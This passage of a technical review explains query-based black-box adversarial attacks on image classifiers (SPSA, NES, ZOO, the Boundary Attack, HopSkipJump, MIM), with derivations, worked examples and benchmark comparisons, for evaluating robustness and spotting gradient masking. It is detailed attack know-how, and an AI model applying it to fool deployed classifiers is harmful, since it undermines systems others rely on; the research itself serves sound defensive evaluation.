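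On a linear score, the attacker gets the same result from using 8,192 directions in one step or splitting them across 64 smaller steps, because the gradient is the same everywhere and the estimates add up to the same total. On a curved score, smaller batches of directions let the attack correct its course sooner, which favours using few directions per step when queries are limited. But when Uesato and colleagues compared batch sizes at an equal total number of evaluations, larger batches took longer to produce their first adversarial examples but produced them more reliably in the end.

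### Which scores are enough

Uesato and colleagues use logits, but an attacker who receives probabilities can compute the same margin from their logarithms:

log p_y − log p_j = z_y − z_j

In *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms*, Bhagoji, He and colleagues take logarithms in this way to attack models that return only probabilities.

The conversion helps because probabilities barely change when the model is confident. With two classes and a margin of 8, changing the margin by 0.01 changes the cross-entropy by about 0.000003. Bhagoji and colleagues needed δ = 1.0 for their attacks on cross-entropy to work well, compared with δ = 0.01 for their attacks on the margin.

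If the target returns only labels, the estimate fails away from the decision boundary. Suppose the attacker replaces the margin with a number that is 1 when the target's label is "tabby" and 0 otherwise. Well inside the tabby region, this number is 1 at both x + δv and x − δv, so the estimate is zero for every v. The estimate is non-zero only if the two queries fall on different sides of the boundary, and as δ shrinks, this happens only for x closer and closer to the boundary.

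Ilyas and colleagues avoided the problem by building a substitute score. They make 50 copies of the picture, add small random noise to each, and average how high the chosen class ranks among the returned labels. Noise sometimes changes the label of a picture near the class boundary but not of one deep inside the class, so the average changes gradually where a single label would not. Each value of this substitute score takes 50 queries, and estimating its gradient requires many values.

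Coarse rounding has the same effect as hiding the score. If the target gives "tabby" a probability of 0.823 and rounds it to 0.82, a small change in either direction still returns 0.82. Unless the probability is near a rounding threshold, every v gives a difference of zero. Rounding is worse when the target is confident. With two classes and two decimal places, any margin above about 5.3 comes back as 1.00 and 0.00, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. When Bhagoji and colleagues rounded probabilities to two decimals, none of their attacks succeeded more than 28% of the time. However, they kept δ and the other settings unchanged, and a larger δ can move the score past a rounding threshold.

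### Seeing past a useless gradient

A finite δ also explains why SPSA can succeed where an exact gradient fails. Suppose a defence rounds each input value to the nearest of the 256 brightness levels before classifying, and the margin would otherwise rise with slope 3 in one of the values. Rounding turns the margin into a step function whose derivative is zero on every step and undefined at the jumps, so a gradient attack has no usable gradient. SPSA with δ = 0.01 measures the margin 0.01 above and below the current value. If that value lies exactly on a level, the two points round to values six levels apart, and the difference in margin divided by 2δ is about 3.5, close to the slope without rounding. With δ = 0.001, both points round to the same level and the SPSA estimate is also zero.

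Averaged over all possible v, entry j of the SPSA estimate is the mean slope of the score as input value j goes from δ below its original value to δ above it, with the other values randomly raised or lowered by δ. This holds even if the score is not differentiable. Jumps and ripples much narrower than δ largely average out, whereas backpropagation gives only the slope at a single point. Uesato and colleagues relied on this difference when they attacked defences whose gradients were missing or nearly zero. Zoran, Chrzanowski and colleagues (2019) later used the same version of SPSA in *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models* to check whether a new classifier was robust or merely masked its gradients.

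If the score is flat over a region wider than δ, both queries return the same value and SPSA estimates a gradient of zero. A larger δ samples the score over a wider region but also blurs its real features. According to Spall, the bias of the estimate grows with δ². An evaluator who suspects gradient masking should therefore try several values of δ before concluding that SPSA has failed.

### Convergence to a global minimum

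Maryak and Chin (2008), in *Global Random Optimization by Simultaneous Perturbation Stochastic Approximation*, prove that SPSA converges in probability to the set of global minima, meaning that the chance of it being further than any given distance from that set falls to zero as the number of steps grows. This seems to offer a stronger assurance, since an attack with this property would eventually find an adversarial example wherever one existed within the budget.

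Gradient descent usually settles in the nearest local minimum. One remedy is to add random noise to each step and reduce it over time, so that the search can escape early on and settle later. Maryak and Chin first prove convergence for SPSA with this added noise. Their second theorem doesn't need it, because the errors in SPSA's own estimates can have the same effect. However, the second theorem requires conditions that Maryak and Chin call "more difficult to check" in an earlier version of the work, *Global Optimization via SPSA*.

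Among other things, the function must be three times continuously differentiable, with bounded third derivatives, and must grow without limit far from the origin. The step size and δ must both shrink towards zero at suitable rates, but the step sizes must still sum to infinity.

An attack on a classifier meets few of these conditions. Most image classifiers contain ReLU units, whose slope jumps at zero, so the margin is not even once differentiable everywhere, and a defence that compresses the picture makes this worse. Uesato and colleagues keep δ fixed, take at most 100 steps and project each one back into the budget. They also average thousands of estimates per step, which removes much of the random error that the second theorem relies on. They concede that the assumptions do not hold exactly in their setting, and cite the result only to suggest a qualitative difference between finite changes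 and exact gradients. The theorem also gives no number of steps after which a search may stop. A failed SPSA attack therefore does not prove that the picture has no adversarial example within the budget.

### Other ways to estimate the gradient

Natural evolution strategies (NES), which Ilyas and colleagues used for their score-based attacks, arrive at nearly the same algorithm from a different starting point. Instead of the score F at one picture, NES considers the average score over random pictures around it, x + σu, where the entries of u follow a normal distribution and σ sets its width. The gradient of this average is

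∇E[F(x + σu)] = E[F(x + σu) · u] / σ

where E stands for the average over u. The right-hand side contains scores but no derivatives, so the attacker can estimate it by sampling. Ilyas and colleagues draw the directions in pairs, u and −u, which reduces the random error and produces the same two-sided differences as SPSA. They then step along the sign of the estimate, with momentum, and project back into the budget.

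NES multiplies by u where SPSA divides by v, so NES can use directions with entries close to zero. Dividing by ±1 is the same as multiplying by it, so the methods differ only in the distribution of their directions. For normally distributed directions and a linear score, the calculation above gives a cosine of √(n / (n + D + 1)), which is nearly the same as SPSA's for a photograph, where D is large.

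Ilyas and colleagues used populations of only 50 on an input of 268,203 values, so by the same formula each estimate had a cosine of about 0.01. Their median successful attack used 11,550 queries, or 5,775 pairs. Averaging all these pairs would give a cosine of 0.15 if the gradient stayed the same throughout.

Coordinate-wise estimation measures the gradient one input value at a time. It is exact on a linear score, but for the 268,203 input values of Inception v3 it takes 536,406 queries, or about an hour and a half at ten milliseconds each. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) avoids computing the full gradient by estimating a small batch of coordinates, updating only those and moving on to the next batch. On large pictures it also searches a smaller space of changes first and gives priority to the pixels that matter most.

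Uesato and colleagues compared the three methods on 100 ImageNet pictures, using an undefended classifier with 75% accuracy and a budget of 2/255. Each attack ran for at most 300 steps. The table gives the accuracy that remained, so lower figures mean a stronger attack:

| Estimates per step | SPSA | NES | ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 29% | 30% | 72% |
| 512 | 21% | 22% | 69% |
| 2,048 | 2% | 2% | 43% |
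| 8,192 | 0% | 0% | 10% |

SPSA and NES perform almost equally, as the calculation predicts. ZOO's weaker result is harder to interpret, because Uesato and colleagues tested it without its search in a smaller space or its priority for important pixels. The ℓ∞ budget also puts ZOO at a disadvantage. Measuring n randomly chosen coordinates exactly gives a cosine of √(n/D), almost the same as SPSA's when n is small, but the step then changes only those n values, although the budget allows every value to change. With 256 coordinates per step, 300 steps reach at most 76,800 values, about half of the 150,528 in an image. On CIFAR-10, whose images have far fewer values, all three attacks brought accuracy to zero within 32,768 evaluations. SPSA had it below 5% after 2,048 evaluations, a third of the number needed to measure one full gradient coordinate by coordinate.

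Uesato and colleagues conclude that the choice of gradient-free optimiser is "relatively unimportant". This is reasonable for testing defences, since an adversarial example counts no matter which method finds it. The choice matters more when an attack fails or when queries are limited.

Bhagoji and colleagues found SPSA somewhat weaker than their own method at a limit of roughly 8,000 queries. Their method changes random groups of eight values together and assigns the average slope to the whole group. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, SPSA succeeded 88% of the time and the grouped method 99%. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, SPSA succeeded 96.7% of the time and the grouped method 98.4%. The two attacks took about the same number of two-sided differences, so the gap probably has more to do with their settings than with the directions. SPSA took some 4,000 steps with one direction each,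 while the grouped method took ten steps on CIFAR-10 with 384 directions each. Bhagoji and colleagues also report that SPSA was much more sensitive to δ and the step size. They describe SPSA as using normally distributed directions, which Spall's condition excludes, so what they tested may have been closer to NES.

A larger gain comes from using knowledge about the gradient. *Prior Convictions* proves that, when directions are few compared with input values, the NES estimate is nearly as good as least squares, the best estimate available to an attacker who knows nothing about the gradient in advance. But attackers can predict part of the gradient, because gradients at successive steps of an NES attack had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, and neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradient entries. An attack that carries its estimate over from step to step and varies whole tiles of pixels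 together failed on 4.6% of ImageNet pictures within 10,000 queries under an ℓ∞ budget, compared with 22.2% for NES. On the pictures where NES succeeded, this attack needed 703 queries on average, compared with 1,735 for NES. SPSA in its original form uses neither kind of knowledge, apart from what Adam's running averages carry over between steps.

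## HopSkipJump and finding a direction from labels alone

SPSA can't find a direction from labels deep inside a class, but at the decision boundary a small random change flips the label about half the time, depending on its direction. Label-only attacks therefore work from pictures on the boundary or just past it.

### The Boundary Attack

The Boundary Attack by Brendel and colleagues is a random walk through pictures that the target misclassifies. At each step it makes a random change to the current picture, adjusted to keep the distance to the original picture the same, and then moves the result slightly towards the original. If the target still misclassifies the result, the attack keeps it. Otherwise it tries another random change from the same picture.

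The attack also adjusts its step sizes as it runs. If the boundary is nearly flat at the scale of the random change, about half of the changed pictures should remain misclassified. The attack makes the change smaller when the share is much lower than 50%, and larger when it is close to 50% or higher. The attack has converged when the step towards the original picture has shrunk to almost nothing.

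On the ImageNet classifier ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack needed an average of 1.2 million queries per picture over 20 pictures. A white-box attack by Carlini and Wagner, which also looks for the smallest change, needed 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes. An attacker who only wants a change too small to see can stop the Boundary Attack much earlier.

Chen and colleagues argue that discarding samples is one reason so many queries are needed. If a change u brings back the correct label and the boundary is flat, the opposite change −u would have kept the picture misclassified, so the failed query is as useful as a successful one. HopSkipJump adds up the directions that succeed, subtracts those that fail, and moves along the result.

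### One iteration of HopSkipJump

Let x be the original picture, and let φ be +1 for any picture the target misclassifies and −1 for any other. (In a targeted attack, φ is +1 only for pictures with the chosen label.) Each iteration t starts from a misclassified picture and has three parts:

1. **Binary search.** Query the midpoint of the line between the misclassified picture and the original. Keep the half whose two ends have different values of φ, and repeat until the remaining piece is shorter than a fraction θ of the line. Its misclassified end is x(t), which lies almost on the boundary.
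2. **Probing.** Draw B random vectors u of length 1, query x(t) + δu for each one, and average the products φ · u.
3. **Step.** Move from x(t) along the averaged direction by ξ = ‖x(t) − x‖ / √t. If the target classifies the new picture correctly, halve ξ and try again until it does not.

The next iteration begins with a binary search from the new picture. After the last iteration, one more search brings the picture back to the boundary.

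The probing step estimates the boundary's normal, the direction at right angles to it that leads into the misclassified region:

ĝ = (1/B) · Σ φ(x(t) + δu_b) · u_b, summed over the B probes

Take an input with two values, a and b, and an original at (0, 0). Suppose the target misclassifies every input for which 3a − b exceeds 6. The boundary is then a straight line with normal (3, −1), which the attacker does not know. Four probes of length 1 along the axes, from any point on the boundary, give:

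| u | Change in 3a − b | φ | φ · u |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 3 | +1 | (1, 0) |
| (−1, 0) | −3 | −1 | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | −1 | −1 | (0, −1) |
| (0, −1) | 1 | +1 | (0, −1) |

The average is (0.5, −0.5), and its cosine with the true normal is 0.89. The two failed probes contribute as much as the two successful ones. If the attack starts at (4, 2), its first iteration and the following search run like this:

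| Operation | Result | Distance from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (4, 2) | 4.47 |
| Binary search | (2.40, 1.20) | 2.68 |
| Step of 2.68 along (0.71, −0.71) | (4.30, −0.70) | 4.35 |
| Binary search | (1.90, −0.31) | 1.92 |

The nearest point on the boundary is (1.8, −0.6), at a distance of 1.90. The step itself moves away from the original, but the search that follows reduces the distance, because the line back to the original now crosses the boundary at a closer point.

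The estimate has the correct signs but misses the 3-to-1 ratio between the entries, because probes along the axes show only signs. Repeating these probes would eventually move the attack towards (1.5, −1.5), at a distance of 2.12, and the published algorithm does not check that the distance has fallen. Probes in other directions narrow down the ratio. For example, a probe along (1, 2) stays misclassified and one along (1, 4) does not, so the first entry of the normal must be between two and four times the size of the second. HopSkipJump draws new random directions in every iteration, so its errors also vary between iterations.

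### The baseline

Binary search always stops on the misclassified side, so x(t) lies slightly past the boundary and more than half of the probes may return +1. The surplus adds random vectors to the estimate without adding information. Chen and colleagues reduce this error by subtracting the average label φ̄ from each label:

ĝ = (1/(B − 1)) · Σ (φ_b − φ̄) · u_b

Suppose 80 of 100 probes return +1. The average label is 0.6, and subtracting this baseline changes the weights from +1 and −1 to 0.4 and −1.6. The squares of the weights then add up to 64 instead of 100, which shortens the random error by a fifth. The useful part of the estimate stays the same on average because the random directions average to zero. If all 100 probes returned +1, every weight would be zero, whereas without the baseline the attack would step in a purely random direction.

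Chen and colleagues prove that the baseline reduces the variance when the average label's distance from zero exceeds a threshold on the order of 1/√B. For 100 probes, the threshold is about 0.1, or a 55 to 45 split. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, they found that the baseline brought the estimate closer to the true gradient, mostly when δ was badly chosen.

### How long the probes should be

A probe of length δ moves mostly along the boundary. In D dimensions, a random vector's component in any given direction is typically only 1/√D of its length, so the probe moves about δ/√D towards or away from the boundary. If x(t) is further from the boundary than that, nearly all the probes return the same label.

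Chen and colleagues choose δ and θ together for this reason. In the ℓ2 version, θ is D^(−3/2), and δ is the distance between the original and the picture before the search, divided by D. A probe's typical movement across the boundary then equals the largest gap the search can leave. Both distances are tiny for an ImageNet picture. At an ℓ2 distance of 10, a probe changes each input value by about 0.00004 brightness levels, which would be lost in rounding to the 256 levels of an ordinary image file.

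On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues compared five probe lengths, from a hundredth to a hundred times their reference value, and the reference value gave the highest average cosine with the true gradient. In *PopSkipJump*, which adapts HopSkipJump to targets with random errors in their labels, Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021) lengthened the probes by several orders of magnitude, and the attack on an error-free target performed about as well as before. The results probably differ because Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also loosened the binary search in the same proportion. The ratio of probe length to search precision seems to matter much more than either one alone, as long as the boundary is fairly flat over the length of a probe.

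### The ℓ∞ version

To minimise the largest change to any one value, HopSkipJump alters two operations. It steps along the sign of the estimate, as MIM does, and it returns to the boundary by clipping instead of blending. Clipping caps each value's change from the original at a limit c, and the binary search looks for the smallest c at which the picture stays misclassified. HopSkipJump still draws its probes from the ℓ2 sphere.

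In the two-value example, clipping moves the starting point (4, 2) to (2.67, 2). A step of 2.67 along (1, −1) leads to (5.33, −0.67), and clipping again gives (1.78, −0.67). The nearest boundary point under the ℓ∞ norm is (1.5, −1.5), which is also the point the ℓ2 attack moved towards when it used the four axis probes. An ℓ∞ step uses only the signs of the normal, so knowing only the signs does no harm here.

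The paper's clipping formula has the original and current pictures swapped in two places. For input value i, the correct formula is max(min(x′_i, x_i + c), x_i − c), where x is the original picture and x′ is the current one.

### What the theorems prove

Chen and colleagues prove one theorem about the path of the ℓ2 attack and another about the direction estimate. Both use a function S that is positive for misclassified pictures, negative for correctly classified ones and zero on the boundary. For example, S can be the highest probability the model gives to any wrong class minus the probability it gives to the true class.

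The theorem about the path assumes an attacker who knows the exact gradient of S and returns exactly to the boundary after every step. There are only two classes, S is twice differentiable, its gradient changes at a limited rate, and the length of the gradient on the boundary never falls below some positive number. The step size is ‖x(t) − x‖ / t^q, with q strictly between 1/2 and 1. Let r(t) be the cosine of the angle between the gradient at x(t) and the line from the original to x(t). The theorem states that, for some constant c,

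1 − r(t) ≤ c · t^(q−1)

so r(t) approaches 1, and the line from the original meets the boundary at a right angle. Such a point is a stationary point of the distance, which need not be the nearest adversarial example. Suppose the correctly classified region is a corridor, with one wall at distance 1 from the original and the other at distance 3. An attack that starts behind the far wall will settle on that wall, at distance 3, and every condition of the theorem can still hold. Real classifiers also have several such points. When Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack ten times on one picture, it ended at basically two different minima, though at similar distances. Chen and colleagues suspect that their targeted attack, which starts from an arbitrary picture of the chosen class, sometimes gets stuck in a bad one.

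HopSkipJump's step size, ‖x(t) − x‖ / √t, corresponds to q = 1/2, the endpoint that the theorem excludes. The proof requires the sum of t^(−2q) over all iterations to be finite, and at q = 1/2 it is infinite. The proof also derives the rate from the convergence of another sum, but convergence alone shows only that r(t) comes arbitrarily close to 1 at some iterations, not that the bound holds at every iteration. Even if the bound holds, it shrinks slowly, by only about a factor of seven over 49 iterations when q is close to 1/2.

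The evidence for the step size is therefore mainly experimental. On CIFAR-10, this step size did better than dividing the distance by t, using the whole distance every time, or taking steps of a fixed length. Searching over many step sizes in each iteration used more queries at first but eventually converged about as fast.

The second theorem concerns bias. If x(t) lies exactly on the boundary and the gradient of S changes at a rate of at most L nearby, the cosine between the expected estimate and the true gradient is at least

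1 − 9L²δ²D² / (8‖∇S‖²)

The bound applies to the average over all possible probes. It rises to 1 as δ shrinks to zero, so the bias disappears. A single estimate from 100 probes on an ImageNet picture is still about 89 degrees from the normal, because a smaller δ does not reduce random error.

The bound is also pessimistic about δ, since it stays useful only if δ shrinks in proportion to 1/D. Li, Xu and colleagues (2020) prove a bound on the expected cosine of the estimate itself, for orthogonal probes, in *QEBA*, an attack built on HopSkipJump. Their bound stays useful if δ shrinks only in proportion to 1/√D, which allows probes about 388 times longer on an ImageNet picture. This fits the finding by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues that longer probes do little harm.

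Neither theorem covers the complete attack, which uses estimated directions and approximate searches against a network whose gradient can change abruptly. In practice the attack works under much weaker conditions than the theorems assume. Chen and colleagues also used it successfully against a random forest, a classifier made of decision trees, which has no useful gradient anywhere.

### Counting the queries

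The number of probes starts at 100 and grows as 100√t, so that later estimates are more accurate. Each binary search halves the line until the remaining fraction is below θ = D^(−3/2). For D = 150,528 that takes 26 queries, since 1.5 · log₂(150,528) is 25.8. Ten iterations of the ℓ2 attack need:

| Part | Queries |
|---|---|
| Probes, 100√t per iteration | about 2,247 |
| Binary search, 26 per iteration | 260 |
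| Step-size checks, at least one per iteration | 10 or more |

The final search adds 26 queries. The ℓ∞ version uses a finer threshold, θ = D^(−2), so each search takes 35 queries. If no step needs halving, the ℓ2 attack can complete 49 iterations within Chen and colleagues' limit of 25,000 queries, and the last iteration uses 700 probes. The attacker can send all the probes of one iteration at once because they do not depend on one another, but has to send the queries of a binary search in sequence.

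Simon-Gabriel and colleagues multiplied the batch size, the number of probes per iteration, by factors of up to five. Each iteration then made more progress, but the distance reached after a given total number of queries stayed about the same.

The case of a flat boundary shows why. Let w be the direction from the original to x(t), and v the estimated normal, both of length 1. The step changes the direction to w + v/√t, up to scale, and the binary search changes only the distance. In many dimensions w and v are nearly at right angles, so √t · w + v has a length of about √(t + 1). Dividing by that length gives the next direction, and the same calculation repeats. After many iterations, the direction from the original is roughly the sum of all the estimates so far, because the step size gives them equal weight. Fewer iterations with more probes each would give nearly the same sum.

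By the cosine formula derived below, 49 such iterations on an ImageNet picture would give a direction whose angle with the normal has a cosine of about 0.29. The adversarial example would then be about 3.4 times as far from the original as the nearest point of the boundary. This figure is not a prediction of how close a real attack will get, because a real boundary is not flat over such distances.

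### Labels compared with scores

The same simple model makes it possible to compare a label with a score. Assume that the boundary is flat around x(t), that x(t) lies exactly on it, and that the target makes no random errors. A random vector u of length 1 has a component along the normal with an average size of √(2/(πD)), or 0.0021 for an ImageNet picture. Multiplying u by its label makes this component positive every time, so B probes add up to B · √(2/(πD)) along the normal. The rest of u has a length close to 1 and a random direction, and the label does not depend on it. Over B probes, these remainders add up to a length of about √B. The cosine between the estimate and the normal is therefore

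cosine ≈ √(2B / (2B + πD))

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues derive a more general formula that includes random errors in the labels, and check it against simulations. When there are no errors and the point is exactly on the boundary, it reduces to the formula above, with D − 1 in place of D. For 100 probes on an ImageNet picture it gives a cosine of 0.021, in line with the figure of around 0.02 that Li, Xu and colleagues report. Choosing the probes at right angles to one another hardly helps. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, show that the mean squared cosine is then (1 + 2(B − 1)/π)/D, whose square root is again 0.021 for this example.

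The next table compares this with SPSA on an ImageNet picture for the same number of queries. The last column is for an attacker who queries the score of the current picture once and then makes one query per random direction. All values are calculated for a flat boundary or a linear score, without noise.

| Queries | Labels at the boundary | SPSA pairs | One-sided score differences |
|---|---|---|---|
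| 100 | 0.021 | 0.018 | 0.026 |
| 1,000 | 0.065 | 0.058 | 0.081 |
| 10,000 | 0.201 | 0.179 | 0.250 |

A label at the boundary is nearly as informative as a score. An attacker who sees only the sign of the score difference needs about π/2, or 1.57, times as many directions to reach the same cosine similarity with the true gradient. SPSA uses two queries per direction, which is a slightly larger factor, whereas HopSkipJump can use one because the score difference at the boundary is already known to be zero.

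SPSA's second query helps on curved functions because subtracting one value from the other cancels any curvature that is the same in both directions, as *When Do Rankings Beat Signs?* (Pan, Xia and Chan, 2026) points out. A single label allows no such cancellation, so the curvature determines the label if the boundary curves by more than a probe moves across it.

The formula also shows how much the Boundary Attack loses by discarding failed probes. If half of 100 probes fail, averaging only the other 50 gives a cosine of 0.015 instead of 0.021, the same as halving the number of queries. This loss alone cannot explain a large advantage for HopSkipJump. The rest probably comes from HopSkipJump taking one long step along an average of many probes, while the Boundary Attack takes a short step along each random direction that succeeds.

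Labels can be combined in ways other than averaging. *A One-bit, Comparison-Based Gradient Estimator* (2020) looks for the vector that agrees best with the observed signs, assuming that only a few entries of the gradient matter. Without that assumption, its answer is HopSkipJump's average scaled to length 1. Pan and colleagues show that the best use of signs from a single batch needs a number of evaluations proportional to D divided by the permitted angular error. If each query can depend on earlier answers, the number grows only with the logarithm of the required precision. Averaging needs more evaluations than either, since the number grows with the inverse square of the error. But these differences appear at high precision. For an error of 0.1 radians on an ImageNet picture, D divided by the error is 1.5 million, while HopSkipJump uses a few hundred probes at a time.

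At that scale, the attacker gains more from restricting the probes to directions that are likely to matter. Li, Xu and colleagues draw their probes from smooth changes, which span a sixteenth of the dimensions but contain about half the length of the gradient. By their formula, this doubles the cosine for 100 probes to about 0.04, although they give it as 0.06. Among other later attacks, the one by Xu and colleagues adds momentum and gradients from a surrogate. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searches directly for the signs of the change instead of estimating the normal.

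Without scores, HopSkipJump needs extra queries to reach the boundary and stay there. Binary search accounts for about a tenth of the queries in the first ten iterations and a smaller share later. The starting point probably matters more. HopSkipJump begins far from the original, so its early probes measure the normal of a part of the boundary that the attack later leaves, whereas SPSA makes all its queries in or just around the region where the adversarial example has to lie. Binary search also relies on every answer being correct, so one wrong label from a noisy target can leave x(t) well away from the boundary, where the probes all return the same label.

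## Laboratory comparisons on undefended classifiers

The calculations for SPSA and HopSkipJump assumed linear scores and flat boundaries, which real classifiers do not have. The simplest experiments on real classifiers use undefended networks, which are trained normally with nothing added to resist an attack.

### The original experiments

To test MIM, Dong and colleagues drew 1,000 ImageNet pictures, one from each class, that all seven of their models classified correctly. The budget was 16/255, and the iterative attacks took ten steps. The rise from 22.8% to 48.8% between Inception v3 and Inception v4 was fairly typical of the four undefended models. The table gives MIM's success rates in percent:

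| Surrogate | Inception v3 | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | – | 48.8 | 48.0 | 35.6 |
| Inception v4 | 65.6 | – | 54.9 | 46.3 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 69.8 | 62.1 | – | 50.6 |
| ResNet-152 | 53.6 | 48.9 | 44.7 | – |

Averaged over the twelve pairs, MIM succeeded 52% of the time, FGSM 29% and I-FGSM 24%. MIM examples from Inception-ResNet v2 fooled Inception v3 69.8% of the time, while those from Inception v3 fooled Inception-ResNet v2 48.0% of the time. *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"* (2024) reports similar rates for MIM examples from Inception v3, with five-run averages of 51.2% on Inception v4 and 47.7% on Inception-ResNet v2.

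Using three of the four models as surrogates, MIM fooled the held-out model 87.9% of the time when it was Inception v3, and between 69.6% and 81.2% of the time when it was one of the other three. I-FGSM with the same three surrogates fooled Inception v3 72.1% of the time, slightly more than MIM did with any single surrogate, so extra surrogates helped about as much as momentum did.

Chen and colleagues measured HopSkipJump by the median distance it had reached after a given number of queries. Their ImageNet target was a ResNet-50, and they attacked 100 correctly classified pictures from ten classes. The ℓ∞ distances below are in brightness steps, out of 255:

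| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump, ℓ2, untargeted | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| HopSkipJump, ℓ2, targeted | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |
| Boundary Attack, ℓ2, untargeted | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| HopSkipJump, ℓ∞, untargeted | 14.5 | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| HopSkipJump, ℓ∞, targeted | 83.9 | 55.8 | 23.2 |

HopSkipJump got closer to the original in 5,000 queries than the Boundary Attack did in 20,000. Targeted attacks were much harder. After 20,000 queries, the median targeted example was still further from the original than the median untargeted one was after 1,000.

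Chen and colleagues also compare HopSkipJump with white-box attacks. On ImageNet, two targeted white-box attacks reached an ℓ2 distance of 0.96 and an ℓ∞ distance of 0.01. The untargeted version of HopSkipJump reached comparable distances in 10,000 to 15,000 queries, but this comparison favors HopSkipJump because untargeted attacks are easier. Its targeted version did not get that close within 25,000 queries.

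The corresponding SPSA experiments are the two already described, in which Uesato and colleagues attacked ImageNet classifiers with a budget of 2/255 and Bhagoji and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers with a budget of 8/255.

### Why the figures do not line up

The norms are the most obvious obstacle to comparing these results. A change that uses the full ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 on every value of a 224 × 224 picture has an ℓ2 length of

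(16/255) · √150,528 = 24.3

For a budget of 2/255, the length is 3.0. HopSkipJump's median ℓ2 length after 1,000 queries is 9.75, well under the 24.3 for MIM's budget of 16/255, but its examples may still exceed that budget. A length of 9.75 means a root-mean-square change of 6.4 brightness steps, and some values change by much more. If the changes followed a normal distribution, the largest of the 150,528 would be about 4.6 times the root-mean-square change, or 30 steps, nearly twice MIM's limit. A single value can also account for the whole length, so only an ℓ2 length of 0.063 or less guarantees that no value has moved by more than 16/255.

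The ℓ2 length also depends on the size of the picture. Inception v3 takes 268,203 input values, and changing each by the full 16/255 gives a length of 32.5 instead of 24.3. Dong and colleagues allowed this length when they tested the ℓ2 version of MIM. With six surrogates, it fooled the held-out undefended model between 81.4% and 89.7% of the time. This budget allows a root-mean-square change of 16 brightness steps, about 29 times HopSkipJump's median change after 20,000 queries.

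HopSkipJump's ℓ∞ version can be compared with MIM more closely. After 1,000 queries, its median distance was 14.5/255, so at least half of its examples met MIM's budget of 16/255. MIM's success rates from a single surrogate were in the same range, 36% to 70%, and required no queries. Queries help most when the attacker has to keep the change small. After 20,000 queries, HopSkipJump had brought half of the pictures within 2/255. Dong and colleagues found that MIM's success on ResNet-152 grew roughly linearly with the budget ε. If the line runs through zero, the 35.6% at 16/255 would fall to 4% or 5% at 2/255.

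Studies also count successes differently. Dong and colleagues used only pictures that every model had classified correctly. In the 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues count every adversarial example that the target gets wrong, including those whose original it already got wrong, so some of the apparent successes may not be due to the attack. Other studies report the accuracy that remains. Chen and colleagues give the conversion:

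accuracy under attack = original accuracy × (1 − success rate)

SPSA with 256 estimates per step reduced accuracy from 75% to 29%. This is a success rate of 61%, assuming that no misclassified picture becomes correctly classified under attack.

The number of queries can matter more than the choice of attack. In tests by Uesato and colleagues, NES, the method closest to SPSA, fooled a classifier on every picture with a perturbation limit of 2/255. In *BlackboxBench*, a benchmark by Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023), NES succeeded on only 79% of pictures, even though the limit was 16 times as large, at 32/255. The most likely reason is that Uesato and colleagues allowed up to 300 steps with 8,192 estimates each, or almost 2.5 million estimates per picture.

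A query count is equally hard to interpret without a distance. Mahmood and Rathbun write that SurFree, a label-only attack from 2020, can create an adversarial example in 500 queries or fewer, but HopSkipJump's noisy starting point would also count as an adversarial example if distance were ignored. Their survey sets out a framework for deciding which published success rates are comparable, and they observe that papers introducing new attacks often leave out the strongest existing ones.

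The sample size limits how finely these results can rank attacks. When the success rate is near 50%, the usual 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points for 100 pictures, as in the ImageNet tests of HopSkipJump, and about 3 points for 1,000. Zheng and colleagues repeated their evaluations on five random sets of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, one from each class, and the results varied little. Individual pictures varied much more. Some resisted every query-based attack or needed very many queries. These pictures tended to lie far from the decision boundary, and a median distance does not describe them.

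### MIM and SPSA on the same models

None of the large benchmarks runs MIM, SPSA and HopSkipJump on the same classifiers, and no published study may do so either. The closest is probably *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019), which tests 15 attacks on eight CIFAR-10 models and eight ImageNet models. It includes MIM and SPSA, but its label-only attacks are the Boundary Attack and an evolutionary search, which it runs only under the ℓ2 norm.

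Dong, Fu and colleagues searched for the smallest ε at which an attack succeeded on each CIFAR-10 picture. The table combines their median distances for an undefended ResNet-56 with the median distances Chen and colleagues report for HopSkipJump on an undefended 20-layer ResNet. All the attacks are untargeted and use the ℓ∞ norm.

| Attack | Queries | Median distance |
|---|---|---|
| MIM with the target's own gradient (white-box) | – | 0.003 |
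| SPSA | up to 20,000 for each ε tried | 0.003 |
| HopSkipJump | 20,000 | 0.005 |
| HopSkipJump | 5,000 | 0.008 |
| HopSkipJump | 1,000 | 0.023 |
| MIM by transfer | none | 0.052 |

SPSA matched a white-box attack to three decimal places. This version of SPSA took less computation than the original, using 100 random directions per step, a δ of 0.001, and steps along the sign of the gradient estimate instead of Adam. After 20,000 queries, HopSkipJump's distance was at most about twice SPSA's. The comparison is only approximate because the networks and pictures differ. It also favours SPSA, which could use up to 20,000 queries for each ε in the search, while HopSkipJump had 20,000 in total. Hiding the scores of an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier seems to give little protection against an attacker who can make thousands of queries.

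The last row understates how well transfer usually works. At a budget of 8/255, MIM reduced the ResNet-56's accuracy from 92.6% to 71.5%, a success rate of 23%, while SPSA reduced it to zero. But MIM's surrogate was an adversarially trained network, which Dong, Fu and colleagues chose because examples from ordinary networks rarely transfer to the adversarially trained models among their targets. It was a poor choice for an undefended target. Zheng and colleagues later found that examples transfer better between models with the same kind of training.

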